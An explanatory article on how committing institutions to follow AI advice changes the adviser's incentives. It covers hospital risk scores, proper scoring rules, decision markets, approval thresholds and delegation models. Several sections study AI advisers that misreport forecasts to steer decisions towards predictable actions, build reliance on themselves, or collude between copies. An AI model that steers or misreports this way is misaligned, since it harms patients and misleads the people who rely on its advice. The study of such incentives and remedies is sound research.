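# How binding commitments to follow AI advice change what the advice optimizes

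## What it means to bind an institution to AI advice

A binding commitment to AI advice is a rule, contract or policy, set in advance, that requires an institution to do what an AI system recommends. For example, a hospital might be able to give extra care, such as a dedicated nurse and additional appointments, to only a small share of its patients, and use an AI system to recommend which ones based on their records. The hospital can let its doctors depart from the list, or it can promise beforehand to enrol everyone on it. The promise changes who decides, and it can also change the advice in several ways, even though the same system reads the same records.

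In this arrangement, the AI system is the adviser. The hospital is the decision maker because it keeps the formal power to act. The decision rule is the procedure that turns the adviser's report into an action (for example, "enrol anyone whose forecast risk is above 60%"). An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation, and the adherence rate is the share of recommendations, from 0 to 1, that the hospital carries out.

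*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a large academic hospital that used a commercial risk score to fill a care programme. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who looked at some background data and considered whether the programme would help. The hospital was therefore more strongly committed to following the score for the first group than for the second.

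### Why an institution would bind itself

The simplest reason to commit is consistency. Two patients with the same score get the same answer whichever doctor is on duty, and a patient who asks why she missed out can at least read the rule. Commitment also has a strategic advantage. *Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026), a mathematical paper on rules and discretion, notes that a decision maker who commits to a rule can shape the incentives of whoever holds the information, and so steer the outcome. But the same paper points out that an informed party can exploit a rigid rule. For example, a clinic that knows which diagnoses trigger enrolment can record those diagnoses.

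Speed matters when a decision becomes less useful with each hour of delay. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts whether ward patients with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. If a doctor has to read, query and countersign every warning, the review uses up part of those six hours.

Another reason to bind an institution is distrust of overrides, which probably has the most data behind it. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) cites a field experiment at a car-parts retailer in which merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time and reduced profitability by 5.8%. Overrides can also be unfair. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports Stevenson and Doleac's finding that race, age, marital status and employment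 all predicted where judges' sentences departed from the algorithm's advice. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) recounts that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a low-risk score when the defendant was Black. Human monitors may also miss the worst errors. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarizes work by Sele and Chugunova, who found that monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

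Some overrides help, though. The same merchants raised profits by overriding the tool on products in their growth stage, where it had little sales history, and *Man and machine* also reports a subset of judges who outperform the algorithm. A binding commitment prevents good overrides as well as bad ones, so the case for it is weaker where an institution can tell in advance who overrides well.

The broader argument became a public quarrel in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios a view within the AI company Anthropic that refusing to hand control to demonstrably better AI becomes irrational. The article also reported objections from executives at Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency,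 according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

### A scale of bindingness

The bindingness of AI advice is how hard it is for the decision maker to reject it. This is different from the degree of automation, which engineers have graded for decades by how much of the work the machine does. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for the remote control of undersea vehicles, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades AI agents by what is left for the user to do, from operator to observer. A hospital can have a system do all of the analysis and still be free to reject its advice.

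Advice is least binding when the decision maker can decline it freely. The doctor reads the list and enrols whom she likes, without having to explain her choices.

At the next level of commitment, the recommendation is the default and staff must give written reasons to override it. The British Home Office has a tool like this that recommends migrants for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. Caseworkers must justify rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, according to *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, the campaign group Privacy International's account of its August 2025 complaint. In a statement reproduced by the ICO, the data protection regulator, the Home Office replies that the tool only recommends and that staff have no targets for accepting or rejecting. Both accounts can be true, because an office can set no targets and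 still make rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting it.

Under a stronger commitment, overriding the advice carries a penalty. The doctor still has the formal power to depart from the AI's list, but if she does, she loses part of a bonus, faces a review, or bears the blame if her patient does badly.

The tightest form of binding is automatic execution, where the enrolment letter goes out before any doctor sees the name. Spam filters have worked this way for years. According to Privacy International, a second Home Office tool also works this way in one respect, since it generates a "harm score" that sets the minimum time a migrant on immigration bail must wear an ankle tag.

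An institution's formal place on this scale can differ from its practice. Advice is binding in practice if the decision maker may decline it but almost never does, because declining is burdensome, penalized or unusual. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives several causes: officials rubber-stamp a prepared decision because they lack "time, context or skills", they follow the computer to reduce their own responsibility, and they are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists "meaningless approvals" as an open problem for systems whose users do little except approve.

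A high adherence rate alone does not show that advice is binding in practice. Doctors who follow 98% of recommendations may be rubber-stamping them, or the recommendations may be very good. Better evidence comes from cases where the advice was wrong and the doctor had the means to know it.

Iakovlev measures bindingness by what he calls the credibility level, the probability that the decision maker's announced plan binds. If the plan does not bind, she looks at the report afresh and does what she thinks best. At a level of 1 the system is fully automated, and at 0 people decide everything. A hospital that lets the computer settle 90% of cases and sends a random 10% to a doctor has a credibility level of 0.9. The hospital chooses this level beforehand, unlike its adherence rate, which it can only observe afterwards.

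### What the advice "optimizes"

"What an AI system optimizes" can mean the objective its designers wrote, the behaviour its training rewarded, or the behaviour its buyers and owners select for. These can differ for the same system.

An AI system's designers specify the target it optimizes. For the score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the manufacturer chose next year's medical spending. This seemed reasonable because insurance claims record spending well and the programme using the score was meant partly to save money. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. As a result, Black patients at the 97th percentile of the score had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The score still met its designers' objective, because it predicted costs about equally well for both groups.

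The doctors' freedom did little to correct this. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and picking the sickest among them would have produced 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected who got in, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the doctors' judgment. Still, even when a hospital keeps its discretion, its decisions can mostly follow the designers' objective.

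Training is a separate matter, at least for systems that learn by reinforcement. In this method, the training process scores outputs and strengthens whatever inside the system produced the high-scoring ones. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, describes this as selection among "cognitive patterns", which are computations within the system that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if it leads to reward, whether or not the designers wanted it. If the designers intend "recommend care to those who need it" but the reward comes from doctors' ratings, training favours advice that doctors rate highly, which matches the designers' intention only to the extent that the doctors judge the advice well.

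Selection continues after training. The essay stresses that developers test a system, decide whether to deploy it and adjust the training if they dislike the result, and that these choices favour some behaviours over others. The same reasoning applies to customers. Suppose a hospital group tries three advisers and renews the contract of whichever one caused the fewest complaints. After a few rounds, the advisers still in use will be good at avoiding complaints, though nobody set that as an objective and no training run rewarded it.

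None of this requires the system to plan. A simple statistical formula can predict costs, reinforcement can produce a habit, and in the contract example the hospital group does all the comparing. The system plans only when it represents a later consequence and chooses its advice to bring that consequence about. For example, an adviser might hold back an unwelcome recommendation in March because it predicts that doctors will then follow more of its recommendations in April. This is a deliberate form of reliance-building, meaning advice chosen because it raises future adherence rather than because it is the best advice now. Reliance-building can also arise without foresight, because selection may favor advice that happens to keep doctors compliant.

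According to the essay, the further a goal lies beyond the reward, the more its success in training depends on how well the system reasons about its situation. An adviser that deliberately builds reliance on itself would therefore be more of a worry with capable systems than with a risk score. A follow-up essay, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, argues that nearly identical behaviour in training can come from different motivations and lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, so a hospital that watches only the recommendations may be unable to tell which kind of adviser it has.

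### What a commitment can change

Binding most directly changes the content of a single recommendation. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give a small model in which the best advice depends on how reliably people will follow it. In their medical example, a practitioner can stay with the usual treatment or start a new one that is slightly better but needs an unfamiliar second step. If she starts the new treatment and then falls back on habit, the patient does badly. With the model's standard settings, the usual treatment is worth 0.50, and the new one is worth 0.55 if she always follows the advice. If she follows it nine times in ten at each step, recommending the new treatment yields about 0.46, which is worse than never mentioning it. The two recommendations are equally good when the adherence rate is 0.95. An adviser that cares only about the patient should therefore recommend the new treatment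 under a firm commitment and the usual one under loose adherence, so binding improves the advice in this example.

A commitment also changes the data by which people later judge the advice. Suppose the adviser flags 100 patients, each with a 40% chance of returning to hospital, and extra care halves that chance. If the hospital treats all of them, 20 come back, and a forecast that was exactly right appears to have been twice too high. If it treats a random half, 30 come back, and the 50 untreated patients still show the true rate of 40%. Full commitment leaves no untreated patients to compare with. (Ordinary discretion is a poor substitute for a random half, because doctors will tend to skip patients who look well.)

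The bias in measured performance increases as a model does more to improve patients' outcomes, according to *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. According to *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024), retraining on the new records makes the problem worse because similar patients then receive scores below their true risk.

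Errors can also go unnoticed. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a model that forecasts death. A high forecast can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and when the patient dies, the forecast looks correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* concerns such models, which stay accurate after deployment but do harm. A hospital bound to follow a model's advice can therefore drop a good model because it seems inaccurate, or keep a harmful one because its record looks accurate.

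Finally, the commitment itself becomes something the adviser can try to keep, renew or widen. When doctors are free to decline, an adviser whose recommendation annoys one of them loses some of that doctor's trust. Under a hospital-wide contract, one recommendation can put the whole contract at risk. If a contract covers 5,000 recommendations a year, and one correct but unpopular recommendation raises the chance of non-renewal by one percentage point, the vendor's expected loss is 50 recommendations' worth of business. This gives the vendor a reason to tune the system towards blander lists. Its staff can do so even if the system itself does no planning. Whether they do, and whether systems learn to favour blander lists on their own, are empirical questions.

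### Paying for an honest forecast

One might hope to fix all this by paying the adviser for accuracy. The standard tool is a proper scoring rule, a way of paying for forecasts under which an honest forecast earns the highest expected score, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. A common version pays 1 minus the squared error. Say the adviser believes that a patient has a 0.7 chance of returning to hospital. If it reports 0.7, it scores 0.91 if she returns (1 minus 0.3 squared) and 0.51 if she does not, which averages to 0.79. If it exaggerates to 0.9, the average falls to 0.75, and understating the risk at 0.5 also gives 0.75. In general, for a true chance *p* and a report *r*, the expected score is

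1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)²

and the last term, the only one the adviser controls, vanishes when *r* equals *p*.

Now suppose the hospital binds itself to give extra care whenever the forecast is above 0.6, and the care cuts this patient's risk from 0.7 to 0.2. A report of 0.7 triggers the care, so her risk drops and the expected score is only 0.59. A report of 0.2 would be accurate if she got the care, but it is too low to trigger it, so her risk stays at 0.7. No report matches the risk that results from it. The report with the highest expected score, 0.78, is 0.6, which is just low enough that she doesn't get the care.

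Looser adherence reduces the adviser's incentive to misreport but does not eliminate it. If the hospital acted on such forecasts only one time in ten, reporting 0.7 would earn the adviser 0.77, and it would gain 0.01 by reporting 0.6 instead, compared with 0.19 under the full commitment.

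## Proofs about an adviser whose recommendation decides

A natural fix for the hospital's self-defeating forecast is to ask the adviser to forecast the patient's risk both with the care and without it. The hospital then chooses whichever option looks better for her. Neither forecast changes the risk it describes, so the adviser can get both right.

The hospital can check only one of the two forecasts. If the patient gets the care, nobody finds out what would have happened without it. An adviser paid for accuracy can therefore gain by steering the hospital towards the option that is easier to forecast. It does this by misreporting its forecast for the other option, since no outcome will contradict that forecast.

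### Accuracy favours the predictable action

Othman and Sandholm (2010), in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, gave a small example of this, which Hudson (2025) retells in *Joint Scoring Rules*. In medical terms, a hospital must choose between two treatments. The adviser knows that the first works with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.25. The hospital has bound itself to use whichever treatment has the higher forecast. It pays the adviser by the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule that takes the natural logarithm of the probability the adviser gave to whatever then happened. The score is never above zero, and closer to zero is better.

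If the adviser reports both chances honestly, the hospital uses the first treatment, and the adviser's expected score is

0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69

If it talks the first treatment down to 0.2 and leaves the second at 0.25, the hospital uses the second, and the expected score is

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 ≈ −0.56

The adviser does better, but the patient's chance of recovery halves. The second treatment usually fails, which makes its result easier to forecast than a coin toss.

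An audit would not catch this. Over many such patients, a quarter of those treated recover, as the adviser forecast. The false figure of 0.2 is never tested, because the hospital never uses the treatment it describes.

Switching to another accuracy score does not help either. Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric score can guarantee both that a single adviser reports honestly on that action and that it is the action the decision maker would have picked had she known the truth. A score is symmetric if relabelling the outcomes leaves it unchanged, so a correct forecast of death earns the same score as a correct forecast of recovery. Such scores are higher on average for lopsided odds than for even ones, and the better action may have the more even odds.

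A scoring rule that isn't symmetric can avoid this problem, as Othman and Sandholm also found. In the version in Chen and Kash's *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (2011), an adviser that reports a success chance of *r* receives 2*r* − *r*² if the treatment works and −*r*² if it fails. When the true chance is *p*, its expected pay is 2*rp* − *r*², which is highest at *r* = *p*, where it equals *p*². The first treatment is now worth 0.25 to the adviser and the second only about 0.06, so the adviser has no reason to understate the first one's chance of success. But this score rewards the adviser for patients' recovery as well as for accuracy.

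Bringing in more forecasters does not solve the problem by itself. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that must choose between solar and wind energy. The company runs a decision market, in which forecasters take turns revising a public forecast for each option, and it pays each forecaster according to how much they improve on the previous forecast. The current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last forecaster knows that the wind forecast is right but that solar's true chance is only 1/3.

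If this forecaster only corrects the solar figure, the company picks wind, and the forecaster earns zero because it hasn't improved the wind figure. If it also claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, the correction is scored, and the forecaster expects to earn 2/9. The company then makes the worse investment, even though its last forecaster knew the truth about both.

### Keeping every action possible

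The most direct remedy is to give every forecast some chance of being tested. Chen and Kash proved that if the decision rule gives every action a positive probability, whatever the adviser reports, then some score makes honesty about every action the adviser's single best policy. Chen and colleagues later proved that, for markets, no such score exists without that condition. For a single adviser there are exceptions, but they are too rare to be much use in practice.

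Randomizing the choice of treatment is not enough by itself to make honesty the adviser's best strategy. If the hospital uses the treatment with the better forecast nine times in ten and the other one time in ten, and keeps the plain logarithmic score, an honest adviser scores −0.68 on average. An adviser that understates the first treatment's chance of success as 0.2 still gets a higher average score, −0.60.

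Chen and colleagues fix this by dividing each score by the probability of the action that produced it. A score from the rarely used treatment is multiplied by 10, and one from the usual treatment by 10/9. The probabilities cancel, so the adviser's expected total is the sum of its scores on both forecasts, as though the hospital could test both. The expected total is −1.26 for an honest report, which is better than the −1.48 for the misreport. Chen and colleagues compare the hospital to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare evenly if any question might be marked and the less likely ones carry proportionally more weight.

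The drawback is that the hospital must sometimes use a treatment it believes to be worse. It can make the chance of this as small as it likes, but a smaller chance means larger weights. At one in a thousand, a single score is multiplied by a thousand, and Hudson points out that a machine-learning system would need correspondingly more training data. The adviser must also believe that the hospital will follow through. If one of the options is a catastrophe, few institutions would carry it out even one time in a thousand, and an adviser that expects them to back down has the original incentive again.

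The remedy asks for a different commitment from the one in the example. The hospital need not publish an exact decision rule. It can read the forecasts first, then choose any probabilities that leave no action at zero, and weight the scores to match. What it must promise is to take some chances. A promise always to follow the best forecast makes the remedy impossible. (A hold-out, in which a random share of cases goes ahead without the advice, is a practical relative of the same idea.)

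Chen and Kash describe a rule that picks each of two actions with probability proportional to its forecast chance of success. They pair it with a score that makes honesty optimal for a lone adviser, but not in a market. If the public forecasts are 0.8 and 0.7, a forecaster who believes exactly those numbers does best by changing both to 0.75, which leaves the decision maker unable to tell which action is better. The division by probabilities avoids this because it makes a forecaster's expected score independent of what the decision maker does.

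### Giving the adviser a share in the outcome

Many institutions will refuse to leave their decisions to chance. They would rather ask an adviser to recommend an action and forecast what will happen if they take it, and then follow the recommendation. Oesterheld and Conitzer analyse this case in *Decision Scoring Rules*. They look for every payment scheme under which the adviser does best by recommending the best action for the decision maker and forecasting its results honestly.

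Plain accuracy scores do even worse here than before. Suppose the best action makes four outcomes equally likely, while another action always leads to a bad outcome. Under a quadratic score, an honest forecast earns 1/4 on average for the best action and 1 for the bad one. The adviser therefore recommends the bad action and forecasts its outcome perfectly.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every scheme that avoids this amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the decision maker's utility, a number that measures how good each outcome is for her. A share might pay one dollar per unit of utility. The number of shares can never be negative, because an adviser with a negative holding would profit from bad results.

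Giving the shares away is enough to get a good recommendation, but selling them at rising prices also gets a forecast. The asymmetric score from earlier works this way. An adviser that reports *r* in effect buys 2*r* shares in the treatment's success for a total of *r*². It keeps buying until the next share costs as much as it expects a share to pay, which is the true chance *p*, so the number of shares it buys reveals its forecast.

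A second theorem limits what the decision maker can learn. She can strictly reward the adviser for honestly reporting only the recommendation, the expected utility of the recommended action, and the adviser's beliefs about any private evidence she holds. She cannot do the same for the variance of that action's utility or the probability of any particular outcome.

This is a serious restriction. Suppose the hospital values full recovery at 1, partial recovery at 0.5 and death at 0, and the adviser recommends an operation that leads to full recovery half the time and death the other half. Its expected utility is 0.5. A forecast of 10% full recovery, 80% partial recovery and 10% death has the same expected utility. Under any scheme that doesn't distort the recommendation, the adviser loses nothing by giving the second forecast, so it may tell the hospital that the risk of death is 10% when it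 is 50%. If the hospital offered a bonus for forecasting the death rate correctly, the adviser would lean towards operations whose death rates are easy to forecast.

The larger difficulty is that somebody has to write down the decision maker's utility. This may be easy for a company, and Chen and colleagues suggest offering the expert a percentage of the realized profit. A hospital would have to put numbers on death, disability, pain and money before it could offer the expert a share. Hudson calls this the main objection to the approach and adds that the approach can also fail when outcomes change what the decision maker wants or her ability to report it.

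In practice an institution would probably use something it already measures, as the manufacturer of the risk score in Obermeyer and colleagues' study did with medical spending. An adviser paid a share of any savings would gain by recommending whatever reduces spending, including too little care for people who need more. If the hospital has also promised to follow the recommendations, doctors can't overrule them to protect patients. So for binding to be safe under the theorem, the decision maker must be able to state what she wants well enough to pay for it, which is hard in the large, complicated institutions where binding is most tempting.

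### Two forecasters scored against each other

Hudson keeps the accuracy score and adds a second forecaster. The score doesn't require anyone to specify what the decision maker wants. His example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance of dying is 90% without extra care and 20% with it.

A single forecaster that gives a single number has the same incentive as before, and its best-scoring answer is exactly 70%, just too low to trigger the care. Ordinary training by small corrections would not settle on this answer, because the forecast would keep moving back and forth across the threshold. Asking a lone forecaster for two conditional forecasts does not improve its incentives. It scores best by reporting 90% without the care and a higher number with it, so the unit withholds the care. The forecaster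 then scores 0.91 on the squared-error scale, compared with 0.84 if it had told the truth and the patient had received the care.

Now suppose two forecasters, A and B, each give both conditional forecasts, and each receives its own accuracy score minus the other's. For each option, the unit considers only the more favourable of the two forecasts, then chooses the option that looks best. If both claim that mortality with the care would be 95%, the unit withholds the care, both are equally accurate about the result, and both score zero. But if B instead reports the true 20%, the unit gives the care and A's forecast is badly wrong, so B gains 0.56 and A loses the same amount. A could gain in the same way, so the shared misreport is not stable.

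An option that is easier to predict raises both forecasters' accuracy equally, so neither gains on the other by steering the unit towards it. Each can gain only by being more accurate than its rival about whatever the unit does. Hudson proves that with two or more forecasters this arrangement always has an honest equilibrium, where an equilibrium is a set of reports that no forecaster can improve on by changing its own. He also proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the action she prefers. Among symmetric scores, he shows, only this kind of zero-sum payment can achieve the result, so an institution shouldn't expect the right incentive to appear by accident.

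Forecasts for the options that the unit does not take can still be somewhat wrong. Hudson offers a stricter rule, under which the unit picks an option that the forecasters disagree on whenever there is one, so that any disagreement could be tested. But small errors would then make the forecasters disagree all the time, and the unit would choose more or less at random.

A more basic weakness is that the two payments always sum to zero, so two forecasters that share an objective lose nothing in total by agreeing to mislead. This could matter if an institution runs two copies of one AI system and treats them as rivals. The main proofs also assume that every forecaster has access to the same true probabilities, which would not hold for two hospital models trained on different records.

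Hudson (2024) tested the idea on small neural networks in the preprint of *Joint Scoring Rules*. The environment had eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation, and a randomly generated network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences favoured actions with better forecast outcomes but did not always take the best one. Hudson deliberately let training account for how a forecast changed the decision, so the incentive to steer the decision was present from the start.

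Networks trained without a competitor and scored on accuracy became the most accurate about whichever action the decision maker took. Their average accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving when it fell. The networks had learned to make the decision easier to forecast. When Hudson trained them on the zero-sum score, both accuracy across all actions and the decision maker's utility kept rising. This held whether a network competed with an exact copy of itself or with a slightly altered version that made different forecasts.

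In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer. Competition between two differing versions removed the steering faster and more completely than taking away the incentive did. Hudson suspects that competition exposed the networks to a wider range of actions. The results held under several changes of set-up, including a different accuracy score and more than two forecasters. However, this was a toy environment in which the designer supplied both the incentive to steer and the remedy. The decision maker's choices were also partly random, whereas a decision maker under a binding commitment would always take the action that looked best.

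### An approval bar fixed in advance

In all of these models, the adviser cares about the decision only because it affects the adviser's score. An AI system may also gain from the decision directly, for example if its training rewards it for getting permission to act. Boutilier (2012) studied experts with such preferences. His solution, as Chen and colleagues summarize it, was to compensate the expert whenever the decision goes against its wishes, so that it no longer minds what is decided.

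Compensation may not be possible when someone else fixed an AI system's rewards during training. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) therefore take the accuracy score as given and ask what the decision maker can achieve by choosing only the approval rule. She first announces the rule. The adviser then reports the probability that its proposed action will succeed, and she approves or refuses the action according to the rule.

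Suppose she gains from approving only if the true chance of success is above 0.6. The adviser receives a squared-error penalty for misreporting, and approval is worth 0.04 to it in the same units. If she approves any report of 0.6 or more, an adviser whose true chance *p* is below 0.6 can win approval by reporting 0.6, with a penalty of (0.6 − *p*)². The adviser gains from doing this whenever the penalty is below 0.04. At a true chance of 0.5, for example, the penalty is only 0.01. She therefore ends up approving whenever the true chance is above 0.4. If true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, her losses from approvals below 0.6 cancel a quarter of her gains from those above it.

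Now move the bar to 0.8. An adviser at 0.6 has to exaggerate by 0.2, which costs exactly 0.04, so it is indifferent. Anyone below 0.6 would pay more than approval is worth and reports honestly. Those between 0.6 and 0.8 all report 0.8, and those above 0.8 tell the truth. Many of the reports are still wrong, but every approval is right. Under squared error, the correct bar is

break-even probability + √(worth of approval)

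and it does not depend on how many good or bad proposals the decision maker expects to see.

This is one of the better arguments for a binding rule. A report of 0.7 falls below the bar but, taken at face value, is above her break-even point. If she makes exceptions for such reports, the effective bar drops to 0.7, and advisers with a true chance of 0.5 can clear it again. If she takes reports literally, deciding case by case would do worse here than a rule she cannot bend.

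Lovén and Tarkoma also prove that she cannot have both perfect sorting and honest reports. If she approved each proposal with a probability equal to the report, everyone would exaggerate by the same 0.02 (except at the very top of the scale), and she could subtract it to recover the honest reports. But a proposal with a 30% chance of success would then go ahead about a third of the time. To separate good proposals from bad ones, she has to make the chance of approval rise steeply somewhere, and a steep rise rewards exaggeration. In this example, a rule that climbs evenly from no chance of approval at 0.7 to certain approval at 0.8 sorts just as well as a sudden jump, and a slightly gentler climb sorts almost as well.

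The method fails if approval is worth too much. An adviser at the break-even point can exaggerate by at most 0.4, which lowers its payoff by 0.16. If approval is worth 0.25, even a bar at 1 lets through every proposal from 0.5 up. The decision maker can still separate good proposals from bad ones by approving only 64% of those reported as 1, because this lowers the expected value of reporting 1 from 0.25 to 0.16. In this case, a weaker commitment to the advice improves the advice she acts on, but she turns away 36% of the good proposals.

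All of this depends on knowing what approval is worth to the adviser. If the true figure were 0.09 instead of 0.04, a bar of 0.8 would let in everyone from 0.5 up. The right bar also depends on the accuracy score. With a logarithmic score and the same two numbers, it is about 0.73. For an AI system, the worth of approval is a by-product of training, and Lovén and Tarkoma acknowledge that the bar is only as good as the estimate of that worth.

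The exaggerated numbers also do harm if anyone else relies on them. A clinician who reads a triage score of 0.8 cannot tell whether the adviser's actual estimate is 0.8 or 0.62. The model penalizes the adviser for inaccuracy whether or not the action goes ahead, which assumes that the outcome becomes known either way. That assumption did not hold for the hospital with two treatments.

A decision maker who does not know the adviser's stake is worse off. In *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023) consider a city that uses experts' forecasts of extreme weather to decide how much to spend on flood barriers. Some of the experts own land that the barriers would devalue, and others have ties to builders. The city knows only an upper limit on these interests.

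The paper proves that if a decision responds to the forecasts at all, no payment scheme with a finite budget can remove the distortion in every case. The unavoidable error grows in proportion to the experts' stakes relative to the city's budget for paying them. If spending is a linear function of the average forecast, the bound on the error also grows with the square of the slope and shrinks as the number of experts rises. A city that responds half as strongly to the forecasts cuts the bound to roughly a quarter, but it also makes less use of what honest experts know.

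Bribes are easier to deal with than private interests, because a city with a large enough budget can make bribery unprofitable. Wüthrich and colleagues give the exact trade-off. The budget must be large relative to what the briber stands to gain, and it must be larger when the decision is more sensitive to the forecasts.

### An adviser that maximizes its score

The most important assumption in these proofs is that the adviser maximizes its expected score. The proofs show which report has the highest expected score, but an AI system might not produce that report. A model trained to forecast from old hospital records, where its forecasts had no effect on anyone's treatment, could not raise its score during training by steering treatment decisions. It may therefore report the probabilities it has learned, even under a decision rule that would reward a different report.

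Hudson lists ways steering could still arise. A system might search over possible reports and pick the one with the highest expected score. It might behave well on historical data and then generalize differently once its forecasts have consequences. Developers might train it by some method other than small step-by-step corrections. Selection between vendors might also cause steering, since a hospital group that keeps the forecasters with the best accuracy records will tend to keep those whose forecasts happen to push doctors towards predictable treatments.

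The remedies have the same gap, because a score that makes honesty optimal does not guarantee that training will find the honest policy. Hudson's networks did move in the right direction. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulated several agents that learned to make decisions together from scores of the kind that Chen and Kash describe. Both systems are far simpler than a language model that advises a hospital.

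Most of the models also assume that the adviser knows how the institution will use its report, and that the adviser cares only about its average pay, not about risk. They cover only a single decision, or an adviser that treats each decision as its last. An adviser that expects to be consulted again could accept a lower score now to gain more influence later, and none of these payment schemes accounts for that influence.

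## Models comparing free advice with delegated decisions

The remedies so far mostly score the adviser's forecasts or give it a share in the decision maker's utility. Another group of economic models leaves out payment. In these models, the adviser cares about what the decision maker does, and the decision maker can either hear the advice and then decide, or delegate the decision to the adviser. The main economic argument for binding commitments, which comes from these models, is that an adviser has less reason to distort a recommendation that the decision maker will not discount.

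### Free advice from a biased adviser

Suppose a hospital must decide how much nursing time to give each patient. On the hospital's scale, the right amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only an AI adviser can determine it. The hospital's loss is the square of the gap between the amount it gives and the right amount. The adviser's loss is the square of the gap between the amount given and an ideal that is always 0.1 above the right amount, perhaps because its vendor also supplies nurses. The hospital knows about this difference.

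The adviser cannot credibly report exact amounts here. If the hospital took such reports literally, the adviser would add 0.1 to each one. The hospital would learn to subtract 0.1, the adviser would start adding 0.2, and so on. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that in equilibrium the adviser in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the right amount. With a bias of 0.1, the adviser can convey at most whether the amount is below or above 0.3. The hospital then chooses the middle of that interval, 0.15 or 0.65.

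The adviser's preferences fix the boundary at 0.3. An adviser that sees exactly 0.3 wants the patient to get 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so it is indifferent between the two messages. If the boundary were 0.5, an adviser that sees 0.45 would want the patient to get 0.55. It would say "above", even though 0.45 is below the boundary, because the patient would then get 0.75, which is closer to 0.55 than 0.25 is.

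The hospital's average loss is about 0.031, compared with about 0.083 if it ignored the adviser and gave everyone 0.5. The adviser is also worse off than if it could guarantee honest reports, with an average loss of 0.041 instead of 0.01.

A smaller bias allows more intervals. In this example, *n* intervals are possible if 2*n*(*n* − 1) times the bias is less than 1. A bias of 0.01 therefore allows seven, and a bias of 0.25 or more leaves the adviser unable to convey anything. (The original general proof contained some incorrect statements, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, repaired. The theorem itself is correct.)

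### Handing over the decision

Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) compares this kind of free advice with delegation. If the hospital binds itself to give whatever amount the adviser recommends, the adviser no longer has a motive to shade its message. It recommends its own ideal, so every patient receives 0.1 too much. The hospital's loss is 0.1 squared, or 0.01, about a third of its loss under free advice.

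At a bias of 0.3, the ranking reverses. Free advice is worthless, so the hospital has to guess. Its expected loss is 0.083, compared with 0.09 under delegation. Dessein's general result is that delegation is better as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision maker's uncertainty. Even a smaller bias can make delegation worse when the decision maker is less uncertain. If doctors can already narrow the right amount to a range 0.2 wide, guessing the middle gives an expected loss of only about 0.003, which is less than the loss from delegating to an adviser with a bias of 0.1.

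The table shows the hospital's average cost when the right amount can be anything from 0 to 1. The last column is for a hospital that follows the adviser only up to a cap of 1 minus the bias.

| Adviser's bias | Free advice | Full delegation | Delegation with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

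Delegation performs best relative to free advice when the bias is small. Cutting the bias from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the loss from delegation by a factor of 100, but the loss from free advice by a factor of only about nine. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, explain that bias distorts communication far more than it distorts a delegated decision. They also describe restricted delegation, such as the cap, as the standard theory's way of balancing information against control. At a bias of 0.3, full delegation is worse than ignoring the adviser, but delegation with a cap of 0.7 is much better.

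Like the approval bar, the promise has to hold even when breaking it looks sensible. With a bias of 0.1, a recommendation of 0.6 reveals that the patient needs 0.5, so the hospital would be tempted to give 0.5. Once the adviser expects such corrections, it exaggerates again, and the hospital again receives one of two vague messages.

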